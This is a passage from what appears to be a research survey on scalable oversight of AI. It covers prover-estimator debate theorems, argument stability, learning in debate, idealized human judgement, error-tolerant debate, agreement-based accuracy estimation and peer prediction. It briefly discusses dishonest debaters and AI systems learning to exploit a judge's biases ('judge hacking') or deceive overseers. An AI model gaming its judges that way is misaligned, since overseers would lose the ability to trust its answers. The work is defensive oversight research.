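4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
5. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities, applies the rule to them, and compares the result with his earlier probability for the claim.
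6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, Bob's probability for it carries over, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. After a fixed number of levels, Alice says once more in which direction Bob is wrong, and a person judges the final subclaim.

In each round, Alice's score is

$$w\,s\,(m-p),$$

and Bob loses whatever she gains. Here $p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim. The result $m$ is 1 or 0, and comes from the random draw or, at the end, from the person. The direction $s$ is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ grows from round to round, so later rounds count for more. If Bob's new probabilities agree with his old one, Alice gains nothing on average in that round. She gains if he changes his mind in a direction that she predicted, or if the person proves him wrong.

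#### Ten subclaims with one hidden flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In the older recursive debate, Bob would have to pick one subclaim to attack, and he would usually pick a true one. Now he can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If he treats the subclaims as independent, the whole claim gets $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so he can rate it as probably false without identifying the false subclaim.

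Alice must then pick a subclaim and say that 0.9 is wrong. Since she can't find the flaw, the one she picks is true nine times in ten. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 when the person finds it true and loses 0.9 when the person finds it false, which averages

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0.$$

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". To do better, she would have to know something about where the flaw is, and the theorem assumes that Bob can use whatever she knows.

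The 0.35 is still too high, because both debaters know that the whole claim is false. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, Bob gives probabilities for whole combinations of answers, so he can state that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every subclaim still gets 0.9, but the whole claim gets zero. If Bob instead gave the whole claim zero and then treated the subclaims as independent, his two estimates for the whole claim would differ by 0.35, and Alice could improve her score by saying that the first was too low.

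#### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that an honest prover does well. If Bob understates a true claim, he must eventually either return to the truth, which contradicts his earlier estimate, or disagree with the person at the end. Alice picks the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth and waits for one of these to happen. Later rounds carry more weight, so her eventual gain exceeds her earlier losses.

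Soundness means that a dishonest prover does badly. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. With $d$ levels and a stability parameter $\rho$, explained below, an honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Against a good enough Bob, an Alice who is right on a share $c$ of the questions can expect at most

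$$\frac{c}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where the margin $\eta$ shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Alice therefore does best by being right almost always.

Under the theorem, Bob needs effort comparable to Alice's only in a loose sense. The upper bound on his effort contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, though a real Bob might need much less. A more serious problem is that the proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody could run the procedure to obtain him.

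#### The stability condition

Alice needs an argument that small errors in its parts can't overturn. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies are sound and support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66, about a quarter, would have to fail to make the claim false, so $\rho$ is about 4. If a claim instead requires all 99 subclaims to be true, one failure makes it false, and $\rho$ is 99.

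Without stability, Bob can defeat a correct argument. Suppose the protocol is set for $\rho=4$ with one level of splitting, so that an honest Alice should score at least 1/16, or about 0.06. She presents a true claim that depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob assigns the claim probability zero and says that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false, without saying which. His estimates are consistent with each other, and each subclaim's probability is wrong by only 0.01, so Alice can win only 0.01. An honest Bob can use the same tactic to defeat an argument with a hidden flaw. The protocol rejects both true and false arguments of this form, which makes it less useful but not unsafe.

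The definition of stability is also where the 2025 preprint's main theorem had an error. Three researchers who later joined the author list found it and fixed it in the July 2026 version. The preprint had limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits errors in marginal probabilities, meaning each subclaim's overall chance of being true, so it covers errors that occur together. For example, if there is a 1% chance that one shared flaw invalidates all 66 supporting studies, each study's marginal probability is off by only 0.01. But once one study is known to have failed for this reason, the others are certain to have failed too.

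### Which arguments are stable

The corrected theorem still concerns averages over many questions, which the team believed was unavoidable for their approach. By October, four of them had a protocol for the same class of problems that works on every individual question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the process repeats until a person judges the last subclaim.

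In the example with 99 studies, suppose Alice says that 66 support the claim when fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 positive answers must be wrong, so if Bob picks one at random, without knowing which studies are flawed, he will find a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 studies support the claim, one wrong answer would overturn it, so Bob can object to the argument without reading any of the studies.

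With five levels of this kind, one run has at least about a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, and about 4,700 runs catch it 99% of the time. Checking every branch would mean examining about 9.5 billion final subclaims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use far fewer judgements. For an argument with $d$ levels and sensitivity $\rho$, any such protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements, counting the debaters' predictions of what a person would say.

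Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar condition without a second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single model proves its answer to a checker who looks up a few human judgements. This works if changing a small fraction of the judgements never changes the result. They argue that this requirement is natural because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers would not mean much.

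Whether important questions have stable arguments is an empirical matter, and the early human debates are not encouraging. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final subclaim to favour the honest side, and they thought requiring this much confidence was probably unreasonable. Mathematical proofs are also unstable, because one false step can ruin a proof, but software can check each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence.

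Some empirical claims fit neither group. The AI-written paper that Viet Nguyen criticised concluded that no signal inside a model would reveal unfamiliar data. A single working signal would refute that, just as a single factor refutes the claim that a number is prime, but both debaters might be unable to find one. To win with a stable argument, Alice would have to defend a weaker conclusion, for example that most of the signals tested so far do not work.

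### Whether training finds the winning strategy

A proof that honesty wins when debaters play well does not show that training will make them play well. Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and Alice could not do noticeably better by committing to another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in any such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a share $1-5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly, provided that she knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a stable argument. Each of these two conditions may fail on at most a share $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the questions. With $\epsilon=1\%$, $\rho=4$ and five levels ($d=5$), the theorem guarantees more than 95% accuracy but allows each condition to fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million.

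Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study how the debaters learn. Questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers each one and debates a responder, and both then see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. The debaters do not know beforehand which arguments will convince the judge and must learn this from the verdicts. A wrong answer from the proposer counts as a mistake.

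In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer can use either a conclusive argument or one whose verdict depends on the responder's reply. If developers score the responder by the number of debates it loses in the worst case, all its strategies score the same, because a proposer with the conclusive argument would win every debate. The responder may therefore learn to always agree. A proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, which happens a quarter of the time, then wins every debate and never corrects itself. If developers instead score the responder only on debates it could have won, it learns to object, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

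Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even with this improved scoring, while debaters that cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore training with cooperating models. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and overseers can't assume that a system that may be trying to deceive them has that goal.

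Their results on judge errors are more worrying. Let $d$ now be the largest number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters can make when the judge is never wrong. For every $d$, there is a class of possible judges for which $k$ misjudged rounds can force any learner to make on the order of $dk$ mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also found a randomized strategy that makes at most $16dk$ mistakes on average, which matches this lower bound up to a constant factor.

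In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each prediction, and over a long run its error rate can approach the share of labels that are wrong. The error rate in debate can be much higher. If $d$ is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds, it could be on the order of 10%. The upper bound in this case is 160%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. These are worst cases, and real judges may be easier to learn from. But misjudged rounds could become more common as training continues if debaters learn to exploit a judge's biases, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls judge hacking.

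### Checking the assumptions

Developers can check some of the assumptions behind these theorems directly. For others, they can detect certain failures but can't confirm success.

| Assumption | What the theorems establish if it holds | Can developers check it in a real system? |
|---|---|---|
| People answer the small questions accurately | In all the protocols, a person's verdict exposes a false step or subclaim that reaches them | Partly. They can test people on small questions with known answers, but debaters may steer towards questions that people get wrong |
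| The debaters can write out the full argument | Doubly-efficient debate catches errors with a constant number of human judgements | Yes, by having them try |
| Bob can use whatever Alice knows | In prover-estimator debate, Alice can't profit from a flaw that only she can find | Partly. Using two copies of one model helps, but different training could give Alice knowledge that Bob lacks |
| Training has reached an equilibrium | In prover-estimator debate, Alice is right on more than $1-5\epsilon$ of the questions, if the other conditions hold | Only failure is easy to detect. A score below the honest minimum shows that something is wrong, but a high score may mean that Bob is playing badly |
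| A stable decomposition is available | An honest Alice can win. Without one, the protocols reject some correct answers but do not start rewarding false ones | Yes for a given argument, once people agree that its subclaims settle the claim. Failing to find one does not show that none exists |
| Average-case error is acceptable | Prover-estimator debate limits the share of wrong answers over a whole distribution of questions | This depends on the stakes. A low average is little comfort if one wrong answer could be catastrophic. Li and colleagues' protocol does not need this assumption |

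## Defining correctness as idealized human judgement

The debate theorems assume that people answer the small questions correctly, but some questions may have no fact that makes an answer correct. Economists can forecast what two tax policies would do, but if one helps pensioners and the other helps students, it is unclear what observation could show which is better. Calling a research direction promising is partly a prediction about its results and partly a judgement about which results are worth having.

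One response is to define the correct answer as the one people would reach under idealized conditions, such as having more time, information and help. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines human values in roughly this way, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Under this definition, an overseer's verdict can be right or wrong even though nobody yet knows what answer people would reach under those conditions.

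### Ideal observers and reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Roderick Firth set out an early version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951). On this view, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and has no personal stake in the matter, but is otherwise normal. The facts must be non-ethical because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

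Reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous, starts from judgements that people already make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these should be "considered judgements", which a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm and with nothing to gain or lose. The person looks for general principles that explain the judgements, then revises the principles or the judgements until they agree. For instance, a grant reviewer might believe that only projects with testable predictions deserve money, but also that an exploratory project without any deserved its grant. The reviewer could weaken the principle or reconsider the project.

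In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person's initial judgements change only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person considers every plausible principle and all the arguments for it, and may end up with very different views. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach that state. The method is also vague for a scoring standard, and Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, found almost no earlier attempts to formalize it.

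### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a more exact definition of what he called "a human's enlightened judgment" in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016. In it, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

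The recursion is easier to follow when built up in levels. Let $H_0(q)$ be the answer that Hugh gives to question $q$ after an hour's thought on his own, and let

$$H_{k+1}(q)=\text{Hugh}(q;\,H_k)$$

be the answer he gives in an hour if he can put questions to $H_k$. Asked whether a new way of detecting deception in AI systems is promising, Hugh might ask whether anyone has tried something similar, what the method assumes, and what would follow if it worked. Each copy can divide its question further. If every copy above the bottom level asks three questions, ten levels of consultation require 88,573 Hughs, or about 44 years of full-time work. HCH has no bottom level.

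The definition may allow more than one answer. As a commenter on Christiano's post notes, HCH is a fixed point, meaning a machine $h$ for which $h(q)=\text{Hugh}(q;h)$, and there may be many of these. If Hugh simply repeated whatever the machine told him, a machine that always said "yes" and one that always said "no" would both qualify. Building up from $H_0$ avoids the ambiguity if the answers converge as levels are added.

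Christiano also describes versions that people could build, in which an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. These versions can't be more capable than the algorithm, and Christiano was unsure whether they would still reflect the person's judgement.

### What the judgement oracle stands for

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the judgement oracle as a function $\mathcal{O}$ that gives every small question a fixed answer of yes or no. A procedure $M$, which they compare to a plan in ordinary language, determines which small questions to ask and how to combine the answers. The correct answer to a large question $x$ is "yes" exactly when there is some proof $y$ that the procedure accepts:

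$$M^{\mathcal{O}}(x,y)=1.$$

Correctness therefore depends on whose answers the oracle represents. Suppose a research direction counts as promising under the procedure if reviewers answer "yes" to at least two of three questions: whether the problem matters, whether the approach is feasible, and whether others have neglected it. Today's reviewers answer yes, yes and no, so the direction counts as promising. With another month, they would realise that the approach isn't feasible, and the direction would no longer count as promising because it would have only one "yes".

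The proofs work for either set of answers. If the oracle represents what reviewers say today, a debate that rewards "promising" is correct by definition, but nobody wanted that kind of correctness. If it represents their idealized answers, the theorems guarantee something more valuable, but the people who judge real debates can supply only today's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the oracle both human judgement and ground truth. Anyone who applies the theorems has to argue that human judgement is close enough to ground truth.

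### Whether the definition escapes the impossibility argument

Defining correctness as idealized judgement addresses the worry that no correct verdict exists. The impossibility argument depends on a different claim, that nobody has the correct verdicts. The definition doesn't supply them, since nobody can question an omniscient observer, complete a wide reflective equilibrium or run an endless chain of Hughs.

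The definition does make a new kind of evidence relevant. If the target is what people would conclude with unlimited time and help, researchers can at least observe what they conclude with more than usual. Let $e$ be the share of yes-or-no questions on which an overseer's verdict differs from the idealized one. Let $d$ be the share on which it differs from the verdict of people who spent a month on the question, and $r$ the share on which those people differ from the idealized verdict. Then

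$$|d-r|\;\le\; e\;\le\; d+r.$$

If $d$ is 12%, the overseer's error rate is between 10% and 14% when $r$ is 2%, and between 18% and 42% when $r$ is 30%. Researchers can measure $d$ but not $r$, so they need indirect evidence that $r$ is small. The natural evidence is that judgements have stopped changing.

### An experiment on convergence

In *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists open questions about human judges of AI work. They include whether judges do better with more time to reflect, with discussion, when researchers pool their answers, and with help from AI. An experiment on convergence could study these together:

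1. Researchers collect a few hundred questions with no checkable answer, such as which of two safety research proposals deserves funding. They mix in similar-looking questions whose answers they hold under seal, such as which of two unpublished studies found the larger effect.
2. They randomly assign people to answer after ten minutes, an hour, a day or a week. Each person works at only one level, so nobody has an earlier verdict to defend.
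3. They vary the information and the AI assistance separately from the time, to learn which of them changes people's minds.
4. At each level, several groups work independently. The groups see the arguments in different orders and use different AI assistants.
5. The researchers measure how often the majority verdict changes from one level to the next, and how often groups at the same level disagree.

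The sealed questions would show whether verdicts get closer to the truth as they settle. If people settle on wrong answers on the sealed questions, stable verdicts on the open questions are little evidence that those verdicts are correct.

Suppose the majority verdict changes on 12% of questions between the first and second levels and on 6% between the second and third. If the changes keep halving, all later ones together affect at most another 6% of questions. But the same two measurements also fit the sequence 12%, 6%, 4%, 3% and so on, where each change is 12% divided by the step number. These changes also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so it gives no bound on how far the final verdicts might be from the current ones. Measuring more levels would help to distinguish the two patterns, but what happens after the last measured level would still be an assumption.

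Verdicts can also be stable for bad reasons. UK AISI notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, which suggests that extra time on a very hard question may change nothing because people are stuck. An AI assistant could persuade every group to accept the same mistake. More thought also cannot replace missing evidence; another year of discussion would probably not have ended physicists' belief in the aether.

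Researchers could still use the slowest verdicts as an answer key and score quicker overseers on how well they predict what people conclude after a week. How closely that score tracks accuracy depends on $r$.

### Why idealize at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges those who think human responses determine the right answer to explain why idealized responses should count for more than actual ones. People change a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be right, and they would lose this reason for changing the batteries. Likewise, giving reviewers an extra week to judge a proposal makes sense if there is an independent fact for them to discover. If their verdict is what makes the proposal good, it is unclear why a later verdict should overrule an earlier one.

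Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester cleans the person's palate between samples and varies the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. These precautions make sense even if a flavour is best only because the person likes it most, since they ensure that the person is responding to what the ice cream is really like. Sobel argues that information does the same for other choices. Enoch answers in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

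Sobel's reply justifies telling evaluators what each tax policy would do. It less easily justifies choosing evaluators who are unusually empathetic or dispassionate, because counting those traits as improvements may already involve a value judgement.

The dispute matters less for much of AI oversight. UK AISI assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, for instance because its consequences would be unambiguously good or bad. If so, there is a right answer independent of human judgement, and idealizing that judgement makes it more accurate, just as working batteries do for Enoch's watch. But extended judgement is then only evidence about the right answer, not its definition, so people could all agree and still be wrong.

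### Whether there is a single idealized verdict

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that defining a person's good as what they would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument. To compare two possible lives, a fully informed adviser may have to experience both. If the adviser lives them one after the other, memories of the first affect the experience of the second. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, somebody has to combine verdicts from different standpoints, and these may conflict.

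The post's main reply is that the adviser need not be infallible. It also cites Stephen Campbell, who defends rankings that are accurate but not perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa, who thinks an adviser can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Judging a research proposal requires much less than knowing what a whole life is like, but a mild form of the problem remains, because someone who has studied a proposal for a month can no longer see it as a newcomer would.

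The order of deliberation may matter for the same reason. A reviewer who reads the case for a research programme first might dismiss the criticisms as quibbles, while one who reads the criticisms first might never take the programme seriously. A person seeking wide reflective equilibrium can even convert to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche, and will then judge later arguments differently. Some philosophers give initial judgements priority, which limits such shifts but makes the result depend more on where the person started.

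A more modest response is to call a verdict correct only if people reach it whatever order they read the arguments in, and to accept that other questions have no determinate answer. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares such cases to heads that are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. The experiment could estimate how common these questions are. If reading order leads groups to opposite verdicts on 15% of the questions, researchers should not score overseers on those questions.

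Disagreement between people is a further difficulty. Christiano defines HCH for one person, so another person's HCH might give different answers. Firth's theory has a single standard for everyone. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory can therefore account for genuine disagreement, since two people who dispute a policy are making incompatible claims about how the same observers would react. But if ideal observers would react differently from one another, neither person is right. Irving and Askell want to take differences between groups into account, but somebody must then decide how. Pensioners and students might settle firmly on opposite verdicts about the tax policies, and averaging those verdicts would itself be a value judgement.

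### Allowing for errors in unknown places

People can also agree on a mistake that reflection doesn't remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide well may still be confidently and grossly mistaken. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that biases can make evaluators' errors systematic. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI-written safety research may rest on arguments people cannot evaluate and contain errors unlike human ones, in which case extra time may not help much.

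*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025, UK AISI alignment team) therefore replaces the assumption of an oracle that is always right with a weaker one. People may be wrong on up to a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, and nobody knows which ones. To protect against these errors, Irving lets Bob, the sceptical debater, choose a set of questions making up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ and change the human answers to them as he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her claim that survives any such set of errors.

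The earlier claim was that most of 99 studies are sound and support a conclusion, and 66 of them do. If the distribution covers only the 99 judgements about these studies, weighted equally, an $\varepsilon$ of 10% lets Bob rewrite nine judgements. He needs to rewrite 17 to overturn the claim, so Alice wins. With an $\varepsilon$ of 20%, he can rewrite 19, and she loses.

Bob can't list his choice for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it whether to reject each question that comes up. Testing Cliff on questions drawn from $\mu$ shows whether it rejects too many. However, Cliff would have to work out much of Bob's strategy before the debate starts.

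The error rate also depends on whether it is measured on the questions people normally face or on the questions trained debaters put to them. People might be wrong on only 1% of normal questions, but debaters could steer towards that 1%. If debate makes some questions 30 times as common as normal, the error rate could reach 30%.

A broad distribution can also make Bob too powerful. The 99 judgements might be such a small fraction of the questions people normally face that he could change all 99. Wei Dai makes a similar point, in a comment on Irving's post, about an oracle that determines whether computer programs ever stop. Bob could corrupt every answer relevant to one program while changing only a tiny fraction of the total.

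Wei Dai also asks how an experiment could verify $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no ground truth. Irving replies that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides "some purchase on ε" if the distribution is known. This amounts to a convergence test and has the same gap. If careful review changes 3% of the quick answers, the true error rate could still be much higher, because the reviewers may share the remaining mistakes. Irving also suggests raising $\varepsilon$ until debate stops being useful for the task, then lowering it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing", and the method would set $\varepsilon$ by how much error useful arguments can tolerate, without showing that people's error rate is below that level.

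## Counting agreement between independent methods as evidence

Careful reviewers may repeat the mistakes of the people whose answers they check, because both groups judge in much the same way. A method that works differently is less likely to fail on the same claims. Triangulation, which means reaching one result by several independent methods, relies on this. Suppose three methods each give the wrong verdict on a fifth of yes-or-no claims. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.8% of claims, and a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. If they always fail on the same claims, a unanimous verdict is right 80% of the time, the same as one method alone.

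### Perrin's routes to Avogadro's number

The French physicist Jean Perrin used triangulation to end nearly a century of debate about whether atoms and molecules exist. Perrin described thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which is a standard quantity of a substance. In one of his own experiments, he counted tiny particles suspended at different heights in a liquid, on the theory that they thin out with height as air molecules do. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, gives the values available by late 1908:

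| Route | Molecules per mole, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | about 7 |
| Particles suspended in a liquid | 7.05 |
| Charge of the electron | 4.3 to 9.6 |
| Black-body radiation | 6.1 and 7.7 |
| Radioactivity | 6.2 to 7.7 |

Each route relied on different assumptions, all of them open to doubt. If those assumptions had been badly wrong, the results could have differed wildly, so such close agreement would have been a remarkable coincidence. Perrin also noted that most of the researchers had worked at the same time without knowing one another's results, so they could not have adjusted their own to match.

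The agreement was better evidence that molecules exist than that Perrin had the exact value of Avogadro's number. His value was about 17% higher than the modern one, 6.02 × 10²³. Agreement between overseers is less striking than agreement between measurements, because many verdicts are yes or no, and two judges who toss coins agree half the time. Researchers therefore have to look at agreement over many claims.

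Philosophers still dispute how much the agreement contributed. Robert Hudson argues that Perrin trusted his experiment with suspended particles most and used it to check the other methods. If so, the precedent is less helpful for oversight, where no method is trusted that much. Coko replies that the experiment depended on too many doubtful assumptions to establish both Avogadro's number and its own reliability, and that only agreement with other methods could do that.

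### Working out accuracy from three agreement rates

If judges make independent mistakes, researchers can calculate how accurate each judge is from how often the judges agree. Let three judges mark the same claims as true or false, where half of the claims are true. Judge $i$ has accuracy $p_i$ on true and false claims alike. The judges' errors are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether a claim is true, one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether another judge is mistaken too. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

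$$a_{ij}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Let $x_i=2p_i-1$, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The equation then becomes

$$2a_{ij}-1=x_ix_j.$$

There are three pairs of judges, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third cancels $x_2$ and $x_3$:

$$x_1=\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}},\qquad p_1=\frac{1+x_1}{2}.$$

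Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of $2a_{ij}-1$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives $x_1=\sqrt{0.48\times0.32/0.24}=0.8$, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives $x_2=0.6$ and $x_3=0.4$, so the other two judges are right 80% and 70% of the time.

With 1,000 claims, the standard error of the estimate for judge 1 is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if the researchers had the correct answers. The agreement rates also fit a second solution, in which the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Researchers can exclude this solution only by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

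This calculation is consistent with the proofs that judges' shared errors can't be detected from their verdicts alone, because it uses the assumption that the judges err independently in place of correct answers. If three judges make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on everything and the formula gives each a perfect score.

The formula also fails if judges tend to say yes, as many of the models that Gorbett and colleagues tested did. Suppose three judges each accept 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones. Each is right 70% of the time, but any two agree on 70.5% of claims, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 82%. Subtracting the agreement that comes from saying yes so often corrects the estimate. Each judge accepts 75% of all claims, and two unrelated judges with that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Replacing $2a_{ij}-1$ with $2(a_{ij}-0.625)$ gives 0.16 for every pair,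 so each $x_i$ is 0.4 and the estimated accuracy is the correct 70%.

### What the established estimators assume

Statisticians have studied such estimates, which use no correct answers, for decades. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) credits Dawid and Skene with perhaps the first general treatment, in 1979. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a method that needs two judges instead of three. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) gives the three-judge formula above and a version for judges whose errors are related.

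| Estimator | What it uses | Assumption about shared errors | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Every judge's verdict on every item | Errors are conditionally independent | Each item belongs to one of a few fixed classes |
| Hui and Walter | Two judges and two groups of items | Errors are conditionally independent | The groups differ in their share of positive cases, but each judge has the same error rates in both |
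| Platanios and colleagues | Agreement rates within every set of judges | Errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow | Every judge does better than chance |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Agreement beyond chance among at least three judges | Errors are conditionally independent | More than half of the judges do better than chance |

Researchers now apply Dawid and Skene's model to panels of AI judges, as in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026). The model sorts items into fixed classes, which suits true-or-false claims better than the quality of a paper, which is a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026) proves that when quality is continuous, part of the model's error remains however many items the judges rate.

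Hui and Walter tested their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The researchers who supplied the sanatorium data had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was proven by laboratory culture, and the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The close match is encouraging, especially since Hui and Walter thought independence most plausible for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, unlike two skin tests.

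*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapted the method to machine-learning classifiers. In AI oversight, the two groups could be papers by two AI systems, one of which makes more mistakes. But the method would require an overseer to catch the same share of each system's mistakes. One checker that Zhou and colleagues tested caught a far smaller share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's.

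Platanios and colleagues tested their estimators on programs that decided whether a phrase such as "Monongahela" named a river, an animal or something else. The programs relied on different clues, such as spelling or nearby verbs, but made many of the same errors. When the team treated three programs as independent, the estimated error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and some of the estimates were impossible. With four programs and a relaxed independence assumption, the estimates were off by an average of 0.5 points. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, they were off by an average of 11.0 points with four programs and 4.4 with eight.

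The relaxed method chooses the solution with the least dependence between errors from the infinitely many that fit the agreement rates. If the judges share many errors, that solution may be wrong. In a later paper with the same main title, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) add logical rules as further evidence, such as the rule that nothing is both a city and an animal.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) treats impossible estimates as a warning. If judges A and B agreed on 90% of claims, A and C on 80%, and B and C on 70%, the three-judge formula would make A 105% accurate, so at least one assumption must be false. In the paper's experiments, groups of judges that produced impossible results were discarded, and some of the remaining estimates were within about 1% of the truth. Even small correlations between judges remained a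 problem, however, and a possible estimate does not confirm that the judges are independent.

### Peer prediction

These estimators take the judges' verdicts as given. Peer prediction is instead designed to give people or models a reason to report honestly. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for settings such as product reviews, where nobody can check an opinion against an objective outcome.

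Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another would not work. In one example, half of all products are good, and good products please 85% of buyers while poor ones please 45%. Even a disappointed buyer should expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased, so a buyer paid for matching the next review can expect to earn more by pretending to be pleased.

Miller and colleagues instead use each review to predict another one, and reward the first reviewer according to the prediction's accuracy. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to the second review. If the disappointed buyer is honest, the system predicts a positive review with probability 0.54, and the buyer's expected score is −0.69. If the buyer pretends to be pleased, the system raises that probability to 0.71, which is too high, and the expected score falls to −0.75. The buyer therefore does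 better by being honest, provided that the other reviewer is honest too. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a related method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how probable each participant's answer is, with and without seeing another participant's answer. With one expert, participant $s$ receives the score

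$$S_s=\sum_t\big[\ln P(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P(A_t)\big],$$

where $A_s$ is its own answer and $A_t$ is the answer being predicted. If seeing $A_s$ doubles the probability that the expert gives to $A_t$, the participant gains 0.69, and if it halves the probability, the participant loses 0.69.

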